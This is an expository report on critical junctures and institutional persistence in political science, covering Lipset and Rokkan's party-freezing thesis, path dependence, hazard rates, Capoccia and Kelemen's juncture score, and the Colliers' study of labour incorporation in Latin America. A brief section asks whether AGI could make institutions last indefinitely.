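# Critical Junctures, Institutional Persistence and the Claim of AI Lock-In

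## Why institutions outlast the causes that created them

Historical institutionalism is a school of political science that explains present institutions by the timing and order of past events. In this literature, an institution is a set of rules and organisations that structures political or economic behaviour, such as a party system, a constitution or a labour code. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, describe the school's usual model as long periods of stability interrupted by brief phases of flux, when much larger change becomes possible. During these phases, which political scientists call critical junctures, actors' choices are much more likely than usual to affect a lasting outcome. A juncture's legacy is the lasting difference it makes.

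*Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research* (Collier and Munck, 2022) relates the school to comparative historical analysis, which has bridged sociology, political science and history since the 1960s, and to the new institutional economics. Scholars in all three reject the assumption that recent causes are enough to explain the present. They instead use what Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, calls "distal historical causation", in which events in the distant past, usually concentrated in a short period, have a crucial effect on outcomes much later. The obvious difficulty is that a cause that stopped operating a century ago cannot be sustaining the outcome now, so something else must be.

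### Parties older than their voters

This research grew out of work by Seymour Martin Lipset, an American sociologist, and Stein Rokkan, a Norwegian political scientist, on why Western European countries had such different sets of parties. Their *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (1967) started from four cleavages, or deep and lasting divisions in a society. Nation-building had set the central culture against the minorities of the periphery, and the state against the church. The Industrial Revolution had set landed interests against industrial entrepreneurs, and owners against workers. Workers' parties appeared in every country, so the division between owners and workers made party systems more alike, and the contrasts came mainly from the other three cleavages.

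Lipset and Rokkan tied those contrasts to three "crucial junctures". During the Reformation the issue was who would control the church within the national territory, and after 1789 it was who would control mass education. In the early Industrial Revolution the conflict was between landowners and the rising commercial and industrial leaders of the towns. Each juncture has two possible outcomes in their model, which gives eight types of political alignment.

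Schooling shows how this causal chain worked. Where the Reformation had produced a Lutheran state church, the church had become an agent of the state and had no reason to oppose compulsory schooling. In Catholic and religiously mixed countries, compulsory schooling under secular control conflicted with the church's claim to educate children, and this conflict produced mass parties of religious defence. Those parties and their churches built their own schools, youth movements, trade unions, sports clubs and newspapers. By the 1960s, Dutch society had been divided into secular, orthodox Protestant and Catholic columns for close to a century. Dutch Catholics who voted for a Catholic party in those years were following a religious division that dated from the sixteenth century and had deepened during the school conflict.

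The essay became famous for its claim that the party systems of the 1960s reflected the cleavages of the 1920s "with few but significant exceptions". Lipset and Rokkan ended their account in the 1920s, by which time most adults could vote, because they thought little had changed since. In many countries the parties themselves were older than most of the electorate and had survived fascism, a second world war and large changes in the societies around them. Lipset and Rokkan admitted that they had no straightforward explanation for this persistence.

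Their own text partly explains why parties persist. A party that runs clubs and newspapers for its supporters shields those supporters from rival parties. Parties already in parliament have a decisive say over electoral law and tend to choose rules that consolidate their position. Parties that organise early leave fewer unattached voters for later ones. Each of these is a mechanism of reproduction, meaning something that keeps an institution going after its original causes have gone.

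It is unclear how well established institutional persistence is. Lybeck (1985), in *Is the Lipset-Rokkan Hypothesis Testable?*, found serious faults of method and measurement in most earlier tests of the "freezing" claim, and concluded that the claim was untestable as Lipset and Rokkan had framed it. Their wording does leave open how many exceptions would count against it.

*Lipset and Rokkan meet data* (Emanuele and Marino, 2025) tests whether the cleavages froze, using 353 elections in 17 countries between 1870 and 1967. The paper scores each cleavage from 0 to 100 on how firmly it organised the vote. A high score requires a large vote for the parties that grew up on the losing side of the cleavage (regional, religious, agrarian or workers' parties) and few voters switching sides between elections. If the cleavages froze, the scores should stay roughly level from the 1920s to the 1960s.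 The class score instead rose by almost 13 points. The other three ended close to where they began, but the church-state score was about 7.5 points above its 1920s level in the 1940s, and the urban-rural score was about 8 points below its 1920s level in the 1950s. Scores for single countries moved much further. On the centre-periphery cleavage, Italy's rose by about 26 points and Germany's fell by about 25. Emanuele and Marino call the evidence for freezing inconclusive.

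This weakens the claim, but the puzzle remains. The index measures how strongly a cleavage organised the vote, whereas Lipset and Rokkan also claimed that particular parties survived. If a Catholic party doubles its vote, the church-state score rises even though the party is the same. A safer claim is that many of the parties lasted while their hold on voters changed a good deal.

### Constant causes and historical causes

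A political party may last a long time simply because the conditions that created it have continued. Stinchcombe's *Constructing Social Theories* (1968) gave social scientists a way to distinguish this from the more interesting case, in which the party outlasts those conditions. *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges* (Collier and Munck 2017) treats the distinction as central to any claim about a legacy.

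A constant cause operates repeatedly, and the outcome is steady because the cause is steady. A historical cause operates once and produces an outcome that then helps to reproduce itself in each later period, whether or not the original cause is still there. If X is the original cause and Y is the institution, then under a constant cause, Y in year t depends on X in year t. Under a historical cause, X matters only at the start, and afterwards Y in year t depends on Y in year t − 1.

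Collier and Munck's example comes from Latin American labour. Workers in isolated export enclaves, such as mines and oilfields, were commonly prone to strike. Suppose a country's unions stay militant for decades. One explanation is historical, that the way the state first legalised and shaped the labour movement set a pattern that has reproduced itself since. The other is a constant cause, that the mines are still there and still make workers prone to strike. A steady record of strikes fits both explanations, so we can distinguish them only if the mines close. If the unions stayed militant afterwards, that would point to the historical cause rather than the constant one. Collier and Munck allow that the two explanations may both be partly true.

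The same test is harder to run on the European parties. Emanuele and Marino find that the class cleavage organised the vote more firmly where the industrial working class was stronger, and the church-state cleavage more firmly where Catholicism was more widespread. Those are continuing conditions, so they could support an explanation based on constant causes. But Lipset and Rokkan describe a post-war Europe in which the parties remained even as living standards rose, a new middle class emerged between workers and bourgeoisie, and ideological conflict softened. The evidence is mixed, and even the share of Catholics in a population, which looks like a constant cause of Catholic voting, is largely a legacy of the Reformation.

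In the 2022 volume, Collier and Munck describe Lipset and Rokkan's notion of freezing as somewhat vague and credit Stinchcombe with specifying the self-replicating loop behind it. To end an institution that rests on a constant cause, one can remove the cause, but if the institution rests on a historical cause, removing the original cause has no effect, and only breaking the loop will end it.

### Two meanings of path dependence

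Social scientists often describe such loops as "path dependent", a phrase they have used in two different senses. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, takes the broad sense from the historian William Sewell, for whom it means that earlier events affect the possible outcomes of a later sequence of events. This is true of nearly everything, but it can still be useful. If a union organises 40 percent of its potential members, for example, the meaning of that figure depends on whether it used to organise 100 percent or 10. The broad sense does not imply that a path is hard to leave, because an earlier event may matter by provoking a reaction in the opposite direction.

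The narrow sense comes from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who wrote that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high". She compared this to climbing a tree. A climber can move to another branch, and must do so if hers dies, but she usually follows the branch where she began. Pierson added that each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely, because the chosen option's advantage over its rivals grows the longer it is in use. Economists call this property increasing returns.

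Pierson chose the narrow sense because the broad one grouped processes that arise in different ways and have different consequences. Collier and Munck note that the sociologist James Mahoney also counts "reactive sequences" as path dependence. In these, one event sets off a chain of responses without reinforcing the original outcome. The narrow sense seems better here because the subject is persistence, and the broad sense covers cases where nothing persists. From here on, path dependence means a process in which each step in one direction makes that direction harder to reverse.

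This is also a stronger condition than having a historical cause. An institution could reproduce itself just as reliably each year for centuries without becoming harder to displace. Such an institution would fit Stinchcombe's loop but would not be path dependent in the narrow sense.

### The hazard rate

The hazard rate helps to distinguish these cases. It is the chance that an institution ends in a particular period, given that it has lasted until then. If the rate is a constant h per year, the share of institutions still standing after t years is (1 − h)^t. At a yearly rate of 1 percent, about half remain after 69 years, 37 percent after a century, and fewer than 1 in 100 after 500 years.

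An institution can be extremely likely to survive from one year to the next and still be unlikely to last very long. Collier and Munck note that the same is true of legacies, since even if the chance of self-replication at each step is high, the cumulative chance falls quickly as the steps add up. They use this point to question the habit of treating a juncture's legacy as deterministic. In *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, Collier and Collier include the end of the legacy in their framework as something that "inevitably must occur at some point".

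If the hazard is constant, an institution that has stood for 300 years is as likely to fall next year as one that opened yesterday. Path dependence in the narrow sense suggests that the hazard falls with age, because reversal keeps getting harder. This assumes that other things stay equal, which they rarely do over a century. It is less safe to infer path dependence from a falling hazard. In a mixed group of sturdy and fragile institutions, the fragile ones tend to fall first, so the group's hazard can decline even though no single institution has become stronger.

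The share of institutions that survive over the very long run depends heavily on whether the hazard, the yearly chance that an institution ends, falls and how fast. If the hazard stays constant at any level above zero, the surviving share eventually approaches zero. If it were instead 1 percent a year in the first century and halved in each century after that, about 13 percent of institutions would never end. Nobody has shown that real institutions behave like this. Lasting indefinitely would require a hazard that is zero or falls towards zero quickly enough.

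### The question about AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some writers argue that AGI could allow institutions, or particular rulers, to last indefinitely. This argument can be read in three ways. AI might open an ordinary critical juncture, in which people's choices determine which institutions take hold, and those institutions then face much the same hazards as earlier ones. It might open a stronger critical juncture, with more at stake and a legacy that lasts longer but still ends. Or it might change how institutions persist, by removing the causes that have ended them in the past and so driving the hazard rate towards zero.

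## What makes a juncture critical

To call an episode a critical juncture is to claim that people at the time could have chosen differently and that their choice had lasting effects. Scholars disagree about how open the choice must have been and how long its effects must last. Their answers affect which episodes qualify and whether anyone could recognise a juncture while it was happening.

### Three definitions

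In their study of labour movements in Latin America, *Shaping the Political Arena* (1991), Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier gave an early definition of a critical juncture as a period of significant change that typically takes distinct forms in different countries and that, by hypothesis, produces distinct legacies. This definition does not require actors to have a free choice. Capoccia points out that the Colliers thought some junctures gave actors "considerable discretion", while in others the apparent choice owed most to antecedent conditions, the circumstances before a juncture that shape which options are open and who can choose.

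Mahoney put more emphasis on choice. In *The Legacies of Liberalism* (2002), a comparison of political development in Central America, he defined critical junctures as points at which actors adopt one option from two or more alternatives. He held that after that choice, it becomes progressively harder to return to the point where the alternatives were still available.

In 2007, Capoccia and Kelemen offered a third definition of a critical juncture, as a fairly brief period when actors' choices have a "substantially heightened" chance of shaping the "outcome of interest", compared with both before and after. Actors have more feasible options than before, and their choice among them matters more. That chance falls afterwards, which implies that their choice has started a path-dependent process that constrains later choices.

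Two hypothetical cases show how the definitions differ. In the first, a war destroys a country's political order and leaves only one workable replacement, which then lasts for a century. Collier and Collier could call this a critical juncture, but Mahoney, Capoccia and Kelemen could not, because nobody had a choice. In the second, a parliament comes within a few votes of abolishing the monarchy but keeps it. Capoccia and Kelemen could count this as a critical juncture, but Collier and Collier could not, because nothing changed. Mahoney's definition also excludes choices whose results last a long time without becoming harder to reverse.

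From here on, this report uses "critical juncture" as Capoccia and Kelemen define it. Their definition requires a researcher to show that the outcome was open, not just infer this from how much changed afterward.

### Which institution, and how short a period

The "outcome of interest" always concerns a particular institution, such as a single trade union, a party system, a policy or a whole regime. A period can be critical for a country's party system but not for its type of regime. Capoccia and Kelemen object to the habit of calling a great upheaval a critical juncture in general, because many institutions come through upheavals largely unchanged. A single institution can also face a critical juncture while the country around it is calm.

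In their 2017 essay, Collier and Munck warn against confusing a juncture with the shock that precedes it. They cite the political scientist Sidney Tarrow, who treats the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a shock and the changes to American law that followed as the juncture. Some shocks lead to no juncture. Collier and Collier concluded that the Great Depression, despite its severity, did not directly contribute to the political dynamics they were studying.

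For political institutions, the choices to study are usually those of leaders, judges and officials. Economists who study path dependence often start instead from many small accidents. W. Brian Arthur, for example, imagined an island where cars have just arrived and each driver picks a side of the road. Drivers' reactions, stray dogs and the position of traffic lights lead more drivers to one side, and eventually everyone drives there. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that this leaves out power. In much of Europe, political authorities decided which side people drove on. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and elsewhere.

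A juncture has to be short relative to the process it starts. A decade could be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later but not for an outcome one year later. Absolute length matters too, because the longer a juncture lasts, the more likely it is that old constraints will return or new ones will form. Collier and Collier's junctures lasted between 9 and 23 years, and the "constitutional moments" in Bruce Ackerman's theory of American constitutional development lasted up to a decade. Constraints seem unlikely to stay loose for 23 years, and Capoccia and Kelemen suggest that a different model of change may work better for such long episodes.

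Their preferred example is the month before Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, which the historian Henry Ashby Turner reconstructed in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996). Turner thought that Germany could no longer return to full democracy by then, but that a military regime was still possible. Barely a dozen men made the decisions. The regime that followed lasted twelve years, about 144 times as long as the juncture.

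### Near misses and tipping points

If several outcomes are possible during a juncture, one may be a return to the old arrangement. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore count near misses, in which actors considered a possible change and rejected it, as critical junctures. They include these cases for comparison. Someone who studies only the European democracies that collapsed between the wars cannot tell which decisions led to collapse, because leaders in the surviving democracies may have made the same ones. Capoccia's research on the period includes countries where governing elites made decisions that helped save democracy.

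Collier and Munck take the opposite view: "no legacy, no critical juncture". They worry that researchers find too many junctures, and they endorse political scientist Robert Kaufman's suggestion that some episodes are "great transformations" without being critical junctures. Their worry is reasonable, but their rule can hide how close a lasting institution came to being replaced. Consider two constitutions that have both lasted for 200 years. One has never faced a serious challenge, and the other has survived three crises in which its opponents almost replaced it. If we knew only their age, we would assign them the same hazard rate. The near misses suggest that the second constitution's risk was concentrated in a few dangerous years, and that its survival depended on how a small number of people acted in those years.

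Capoccia and Kelemen do not count tipping points as critical junctures, although an institution changes quickly in both. At a tipping point, pressure builds slowly until it passes a threshold and sets off the change. Their reason is that the probability of the change rises steadily, so no brief period stands out as one in which choices were especially likely to matter. They do allow that action just before the threshold might have prevented the change.

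The Reform Act of 1832, which changed how the British elected their parliament, shows how hard it can be to tell a critical juncture from a tipping point. Some scholars attribute the Act to a long, continuous build-up of pressure, which would make 1832 a tipping point. Capoccia contrasts this view with that of Thomas Ertman, who explains the reforms of 1827–1835 by the decisions of a few actors, above all the Tory leaders Peel and Wellington. Ertman's evidence is that demand for parliamentary reform had existed since the mid-eighteenth century but had not grown steadily. It rose during economic distress or budget crises and fell during prosperity or national emergencies. This evidence favours Ertman because it shows that pressure repeatedly subsided and did not simply accumulate. It does not establish how long Peel and Wellington could have delayed reform if they had acted differently.

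### Scoring rival junctures

Two historians may each make a good case that a different episode was the critical juncture behind the same outcome. To compare such claims, Capoccia and Kelemen propose a score:

CJ = [(P2 − P1) / (1 − ln P2)] × ln(T2 / T1)

CJ is the criticalness of the juncture with respect to an outcome, Y. P1 is the lowest probability of Y immediately before or during the juncture, and P2 is its probability once the juncture is over. T1 is the duration of the juncture, T2 is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm.

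The part in square brackets takes the rise in probability, P2 − P1, and divides it by a term that lowers the score when the outcome is still far from certain after the juncture. The divisor is 1 when P2 is 1 and about 1.51 when P2 is 0.6. The other factor, ln(T2 / T1), gives higher scores to junctures that are brief relative to how long their effects last. Capoccia and Kelemen use the logarithm because otherwise the highest scores would go to events in the remote past, even if those events had barely changed the probability of the outcome.

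They illustrate the idea by comparing decisions taken years before an outcome, which raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, with decisions taken hours before it, which raised it from 0.9 to 0.95. The table applies the formula to both pairs of probabilities and to an invented near miss. It uses an assumed T2 / T1 ratio of ten throughout to isolate the effect of the probability jump.

| Episode | P1 | P2 | T2 / T1 | Score |
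| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large rise in probability | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.76 |
| Small rise when the outcome was already likely | 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.11 |
| Near miss | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.25 |

With the ratio equal, the large rise scores about seven times as high as the small one. To match the large rise's score through duration alone, the small rise would need the time to its outcome to be about nine million times the length of the juncture. The near miss shows why P1 is the lowest probability before or during the juncture. Suppose an old institution's probability of survival was 0.9 before a crisis, fell to 0.3 at the worst moment and then recovered to 0.9. Comparing only the probabilities before and after the crisis would give a score of zero, even though the institution's survival had been in doubt.

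Capoccia and Kelemen apply the same reasoning, without numbers, to the growth of European law. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome (1958) allowed national courts to refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested the provision, and the member states did not foresee its effects. The procedure brought the court many cases. National judges came to see the court as a possible ally in domestic disputes, and litigants hoped to use European law to change national policy, so both groups had reasons to keep using the procedure. In 1963 and 1964 the court ruled that individuals could rely on European law in national courts, and that European law took precedence over conflicting national law.

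Both rulings were necessary for the legal order that developed later, yet Capoccia and Kelemen consider them far less critical than Article 177. Governments and national judges accepted the two doctrines only gradually, up to 1979, which would make the juncture sixteen years long. The court also had a constant interest in extending European law and a steady supply of cases. It might well have established the doctrines later if it had not done so in 1963 and 1964, so the rulings add little to the score even though they were necessary.

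The score is a heuristic, and Capoccia and Kelemen do not want historians to calculate it for real cases, where nobody knows the probabilities. Its purpose is to make explicit what scholars already do when they argue over rival junctures.

The time factor is also ambiguous. Capoccia and Kelemen describe it as the duration of the juncture's impact relative to the duration of the juncture itself, but they define T2 as the interval before the outcome occurs. If a regime takes power the moment a juncture ends, that interval is zero and the score is meaningless, even if the regime lasts for decades. In their German example they instead use the regime's twelve years, which suits questions about persistence better. However, the time factor has no upper limit, while the probability factor cannot exceed 1. Oddly, a juncture whose legacy never ended would therefore have an infinite score, however slightly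 it had raised the probability of that legacy.

### Choice and structure

Capoccia and Kelemen make contingency the defining feature of a critical juncture. The political scientists Dan Slater and Erica Simmons disagreed in *Informative Regress* (2010), which introduced the idea of critical antecedents, differences between countries that exist before a common juncture and combine with people's choices during it to produce different outcomes. Collier and Munck summarize critical antecedents as shaping both the options that actors face and the long-term results.

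For example, in Collier and Munck's 2022 edited volume, the economist James Robinson treats the colonisation of the Americas as a shock that opened new opportunities for power and wealth in several countries. These countries responded differently because Britain had a constitutional monarchy while Spain and Portugal had absolutist ones, and because indigenous populations varied in density and organisation. The resulting colonial institutions put North America and Spanish America on different economic paths. Much of the divergence therefore existed, in a weaker form, before the colonists made any choices.

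Soifer (2010), in *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, divided the causes at work in a juncture differently, into permissive and productive conditions. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on what people can do. Productive conditions make cases diverge while those constraints are loose. The episode counts as a critical juncture if, after it ends, something reinforces the divergence. In Germany in January 1933, the social and political crisis would be a permissive condition, and the dealings among Turner's dozen men would be a productive one. The distinction helps explain why some crises produce no institutional change, since loose constraints alone do not move an institution in any direction. According to Capoccia, Soifer calls himself agnostic about the relative weight of choice and structure.

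Capoccia's main reply to the structural accounts is that they treat political decisions as a black box. He gives three situations in which this goes wrong. Conditions may favour a reform for decades without producing it because no politician mobilises the people who want it, as in Britain before 1832. A reform may also fail narrowly even though conditions favoured it. And bargaining may produce an institution that none of the participants wanted, so even someone who knew all their interests could not have predicted the result.

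The two sides disagree mostly about how much antecedent conditions and agency each contributed in a given case. Capoccia and Kelemen take their idea of contingency from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who wrote of studying "what happened in the context of what could have happened". In this sense, contingency means that actors choose within a range of options set by prior conditions, not that outcomes are random. Slater and Simmons accept that antecedents work together with agency. Rachel Beatty Riedl and Kenneth Roberts, also in the 2022 volume, propose to treat the relative contribution of each as an empirical question. They distinguish "generative" junctures, in which contingent choice contributes more to the outcome, from "activating" ones, in which antecedent conditions contribute more.

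A harder problem is that an antecedent condition might cause both the choice and the supposed legacy. David Waldner, another contributor, calls this a backdoor path. Suppose that where the Catholic Church was strong, governments were more likely to leave schools in its hands, and that the Church's strength also kept Catholic parties popular a century later. Church schools and Catholic parties would then occur together even if the schools had no effect on the parties. The Church's strength may be what Stinchcombe called a constant cause, or an old cause that affected schools and parties separately. A choice unaffected by antecedent conditions would avoid the problem, much as random assignment does in an experiment. But, as Waldner argues, defining junctures as contingent does not remove backdoor paths. A researcher still has to show that the choice was independent of whatever else could have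 produced the legacy.

Munck (2021), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Critical Juncture Research*, went further and argued that some of the framework's core ideas need to change. One difficulty he raises is infinite regress. If a juncture explains the present, something earlier presumably explains the juncture, and so on without end. Robinson, for example, traces the differences between British, Spanish and Portuguese institutions to an earlier critical juncture, the collapse of the Western Roman Empire, and a historian could surely go back further. Another difficulty is explaining how an event that happened once, long ago, can still affect the present.

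Munck's solution, as Collier and Munck present it, is to define critical junctures as rapid, discontinuous, large-scale changes with a persistent effect. He does not make contingency part of the definition. A discontinuity gives the historian a starting point because it creates something new, and Stinchcombe's self-replicating loop then connects that distant event to the present. Munck also wants researchers to combine internal with external sources of change, and structure with agency, and to say more about the mechanisms that stabilise a legacy.

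This solves the problem of where to begin, but it has drawbacks. Contingency could also stop the regress, since a choice that earlier events did not settle is a natural place for an explanation to start. Munck's requirement of large-scale change also fits poorly with Article 177, a minor provision whose effects became large only later. And if the reason for studying junctures is to learn when people can alter long-run outcomes, a definition that includes changes nobody could have averted is less useful. Munck's criterion seems better for deciding where a historical account should begin, and Capoccia and Kelemen's for deciding whether anyone's choice made a difference.

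### Recognising a juncture before its legacy is known

If the definition of a critical juncture includes a lasting legacy, nobody can confirm one until enough time has passed to show that the legacy lasted. A few years may not be enough, because a change can provoke a reaction, which can provoke another, and an observer may mistake one stage of this sequence for the final result.

Roberts faced this problem when he studied the market reforms of late twentieth-century Latin American governments. He argued that the reforms had reshaped party systems, and that the result in each country depended on whether conservatives had led the reforms and whether a major party of the left was there to oppose them. As Collier and Munck recount, he recast the argument several times over the years, and the differing party systems began to be identifiable only when the region turned left in the early twenty-first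 century. When he published in 2014, he still described the legacy as tentative.

Other contributors to the 2022 volume disagree about how much anyone can say so early. Taylor Boas argues that recent evidence can rule out some possibilities but cannot establish that a legacy will endure. For instance, Roberts could show that party alignments had not shifted in the same way everywhere, whereas a uniform shift would have refuted his claim. Samuel Handlin is more optimistic and thinks researchers can test rival arguments against each other before the long-term outcome is clear. Timothy Scully's study of Chile shows the risk of judging a juncture by how dramatic the events were. He asked whether the Pinochet dictatorship of 1973–1990 had destroyed the country's strong political centre, and concluded that Chile still had a viable one.

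Capoccia and Kelemen's definition leaves more room for early judgement. An observer could establish at the time that the usual constraints had weakened, that several options were open and that certain people could choose among them. The observer could not yet know whether later choices would matter less or how long the result would last, so contemporaries can at most identify a candidate juncture.

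Counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened if something had been different, help test whether a moment was open. Without restrictions they prove little, since one can always imagine a wiser leader or a luckier army. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore endorse a "minimal-rewrite rule", which limits the historian to small departures from the record. One way to apply it is to examine only options that were available and that the relevant actors considered and narrowly rejected. The alternative should also be consistent with theory, so that there is some general reason to think actors in that position might have chosen it. These restrictions make the question partly a matter of evidence, because rejected options can leave as full a record as adopted ones.

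Turner's study of January 1933 shows what such a test involves. He had to establish that the men in charge could have decided otherwise, and that a different decision would have mattered. On the first point, he considered whether powerful interests had directed them from behind the scenes, and concluded that they had been free to follow their own inclinations. On the second, he noted that the army could control public order, that many in the military were hostile to Hitler and that the Nazi party was losing votes. A military regime was therefore a plausible alternative. None of this evidence depends on knowing how long the Nazi regime lasted. A well-informed German could have known some of it at the time, although Turner's conclusion on the first point relied on documents that became available only much later.

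Comparing countries can strengthen the case that a juncture was critical. When similar countries face similar crises, leaders in one may choose an option that leaders in another rejected, so researchers can observe its consequences. The comparison is weaker when the crises occur at different times. Politicians who faced a fascist movement later, for example, could learn from what had happened elsewhere, so their decisions were not independent of the earlier cases.

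Even a careful observer can miss a juncture, however. The governments that accepted Article 177 could easily have left it out, but they did not treat the decision as important because they did not foresee what courts and litigants would do with the provision. An observer looking for moments when powerful people feel that much is at stake would have missed this one.

The counterfactual method also becomes less reliable as the supposed legacy gets longer. The minimal-rewrite rule excludes cases in which so much time separates the choice from its effect that other things could not plausibly have stayed equal. Historians can argue with some confidence that German leaders could have kept Hitler out of office in January 1933, but they can say much less confidently what Germany would then have been like in 1960. A longer legacy raises a juncture's score, but each decade brings other events that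 might have produced the same outcome, or ended it, whatever people had chosen.

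## The model case of labour movements in Latin America

Collier and Collier developed their framework in *Shaping the Political Arena* by comparing eight Latin American countries. They argued that the way each state first brought organised labour into legal politics shaped the country's party system for decades. Collier and Munck use the book as their running example of how to support a claim about a critical juncture.

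### What incorporation meant

Around 1900, Latin American governments treated strikes mainly as a matter for the police and the army. Incorporation was the move from repression to legal recognition and regulation. The book defines an incorporation period as the state's first sustained and at least partly successful attempt to support and shape an institutionalised labour movement. Governments legalised unions, created a system of industrial relations and set a pattern for how unions and political parties would deal with each other.

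Governments usually attached conditions when they recognised unions. A government might offer a union a legal monopoly in its trade or a guaranteed income, and in return claim the right to approve its leaders or forbid its strikes. Some governments also wanted workers' votes, while others wanted workers to stay out of politics.

Incorporation began in 1903 in Uruguay but only in 1943 in Argentina. Governments had little reason to act until there were enough organised workers to worry them. The date also depended on when reformers could take power from the landowning and exporting elites. In Chile incorporation began with Arturo Alessandri's election in 1920, and in Brazil with the revolt that made Getúlio Vargas president in 1930. Reforming presidents took office in Argentina in 1916 and in Peru in 1919, but neither built a lasting system, and incorporation began in both countries at least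 twenty years later.

These dates are open to dispute. As Collier and Munck recount, specialists on Argentina have asked whether incorporation began in the 1930s, before Juan Perón. In Peru, Augusto Leguía's government took significant initiatives towards labour in 1919 and 1920. Collier and Collier concluded that neither episode met their definition. The dating matters because they pair Peru with Argentina as countries where a populist movement, one that rallied workers against the established elite, led incorporation. Peru's populist party, APRA, did not yet exist in 1919, so the pairing would not hold if incorporation began then.

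### Four pairs of countries

The study's main division is between control and mobilisation. In Brazil and Chile, largely authoritarian governments wanted a labour movement without independent politics. In the other six countries, a party or political movement sought workers' support, usually under a more democratic regime. These six differ in whether the party was traditional or populist, and in whether it mobilised peasants as well as workers.

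| Countries and incorporation periods | Who led incorporation | Whom they mobilised | Later party system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil (1930–45), Chile (1920–31) | The state, under Vargas in Brazil and under Alessandri and then Carlos Ibáñez in Chile | Few people, since the aim was control | Many parties, with growing polarisation |
| Mexico (1917–40), Venezuela (1935–48) | Mexico's post-revolutionary leaders; in Venezuela, chiefly the Democratic Action party | Workers and peasants | Integrative, with unions tied to a broad party that moved to the centre |
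| Uruguay (1903–16), Colombia (1930–45) | A traditional party: the Colorados under José Batlle y Ordóñez, and the Liberals, above all under Alfonso López Pumarejo | Workers, mainly as voters | Two traditional parties kept winning elections, with weak ties to unions |
| Peru (1939–48), Argentina (1943–55) | A populist movement: APRA in Peru, Perón's in Argentina | Mainly urban and other organised workers | Stalemate, with the army and other opponents blocking the populist party |

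The countries within a pair were often very different. Argentina was much richer and more urban than Peru, and had no large indigenous peasantry like Peru's. If both ended in stalemate, neither wealth nor social composition is likely to fully explain the outcome.

### Brazil and Mexico in five steps

David Collier has since revised the framework into a template of five steps: antecedent conditions, a cleavage or shock, the critical juncture, its aftermath and its legacy. In the aftermath, according to Collier and Munck's *Introduction* (2022), opponents contest the changes and reverse or accept them. Sidney Tarrow's chapter in the same volume shows why this step matters. Of the three countries he compares, France had the most explosive protests in 1968, but a conservative reaction reversed most of the resulting changes. Protests in Italy and the United States left a larger legacy.

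Brazil and Mexico differed most in the countryside. In Brazil before 1930, landowners controlled both rural workers and their votes. They kept much of that control under Vargas, so reformers had to compromise with them. In Mexico, large estates had absorbed much village land before 1910, and many peasants took up arms in the revolution that began that year. Reformers there could therefore find allies among the peasants.

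The cleavage was similar in Mexico and Brazil. Factories, railways and mines had created a working class whose strikes alarmed governments. Mexican troops killed striking textile workers at Río Blanco in 1907, and a general strike stopped much of São Paulo in 1917. Politicians began to debate the "social question" of how to accommodate the working class as a new political force.

During the juncture, the two governments took opposite approaches to labour. Vargas created a labour ministry within weeks of taking power, and from 1931 a union needed the ministry's recognition to have legal standing. From 1937 he ruled as a dictator and banned strikes and political parties. In 1940 his government introduced a union tax, which took a day's pay each year from every worker in a trade, including non-members. Rural workers gained very little from his labour policies.

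Mexico's constitution of 1917 guaranteed the rights to organise and to strike. Lázaro Cárdenas, president from 1934 to 1940, backed strikers, distributed land to hundreds of thousands of peasants and nationalised foreign oil companies after a labour dispute. In 1938 he reorganised the ruling party, giving workers and peasants their own sections.

In the aftermath, both countries partly reversed direction. The Brazilian army removed Vargas in October 1945, and competitive elections returned. Vargas had founded a Labour Party earlier that year, but it was one of many parties and competed with the Communists for the unions. In Mexico, Cárdenas's successors moved to the right. They slowed land reform and helped moderates defeat radicals in the union leadership, but they kept workers and peasants in the ruling party.

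By the early 1960s, Brazil and Mexico each had roughly the opposite of what their incorporation periods might have led people to expect. Vargas had tried to keep workers out of politics, but Brazil now had increasingly radical unions with no firm tie to a party of the centre, and the army seized power in 1964. Cárdenas had mobilised workers and peasants on a huge scale, but Mexico's main unions now belonged to a conservative governing party, which held the presidency until 2000. The lasting difference between the two countries was whether unions had a secure tie to a party that could win and keep office.

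### Producing and reproducing a legacy

The Mexican case shows why Collier and Collier separate the mechanisms that produce a legacy from those that reproduce it. Cárdenas needed union support in the mid-1930s against Plutarco Elías Calles, a former president who was trying to control the government from outside it. That helps explain how his alliance with the unions formed, but not why the unions were still in the party in 1970, when Calles was no longer a threat. By then the party was giving union leaders seats in Congress, and the government could refuse to register rival unions. These mechanisms of reproduction would have worked in much the same way if the alliance had formed for some other reason.

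A critical juncture can produce its legacy immediately. Collier and Munck cite Sebastián Mazzuca's study of state formation in nineteenth-century Latin America, where settling borders ended the juncture and created the legacy at the same time, by fixing which rich and poor regions each country contained. In the labour cases, the legacy took longer to form because incorporation provoked a reaction, which often provoked another. Collier and Munck also use increasing returns to explain how a pattern becomes established, whereas social scientists more often use the idea to explain why a pattern lasts.

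It is harder to say what was being reproduced in Argentina, where governments kept falling. The army overthrew Perón in 1955 and banned his party, which still had the loyalty of most unions and a very large share of voters. Arturo Frondizi won the presidency in 1958 with Peronist votes. When he let Peronists stand in elections in 1962, they won several provinces and the army removed him. The next elected president took office in 1963, after the authorities had again restricted the Peronists, and the army removed him in 1966. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell called this an "impossible game" because a civilian president needed Peronist support to govern effectively, but the army would not tolerate the concessions needed to win it.

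Collier and Collier follow O'Donnell in treating this instability as a stable legacy. That is defensible because the same conflict between the same groups kept bringing governments down. But if both stability and instability qualify as legacies, almost any outcome could. The claim therefore needs evidence of a specific recurring conflict, which Argentina provides, rather than just a long list of coups.

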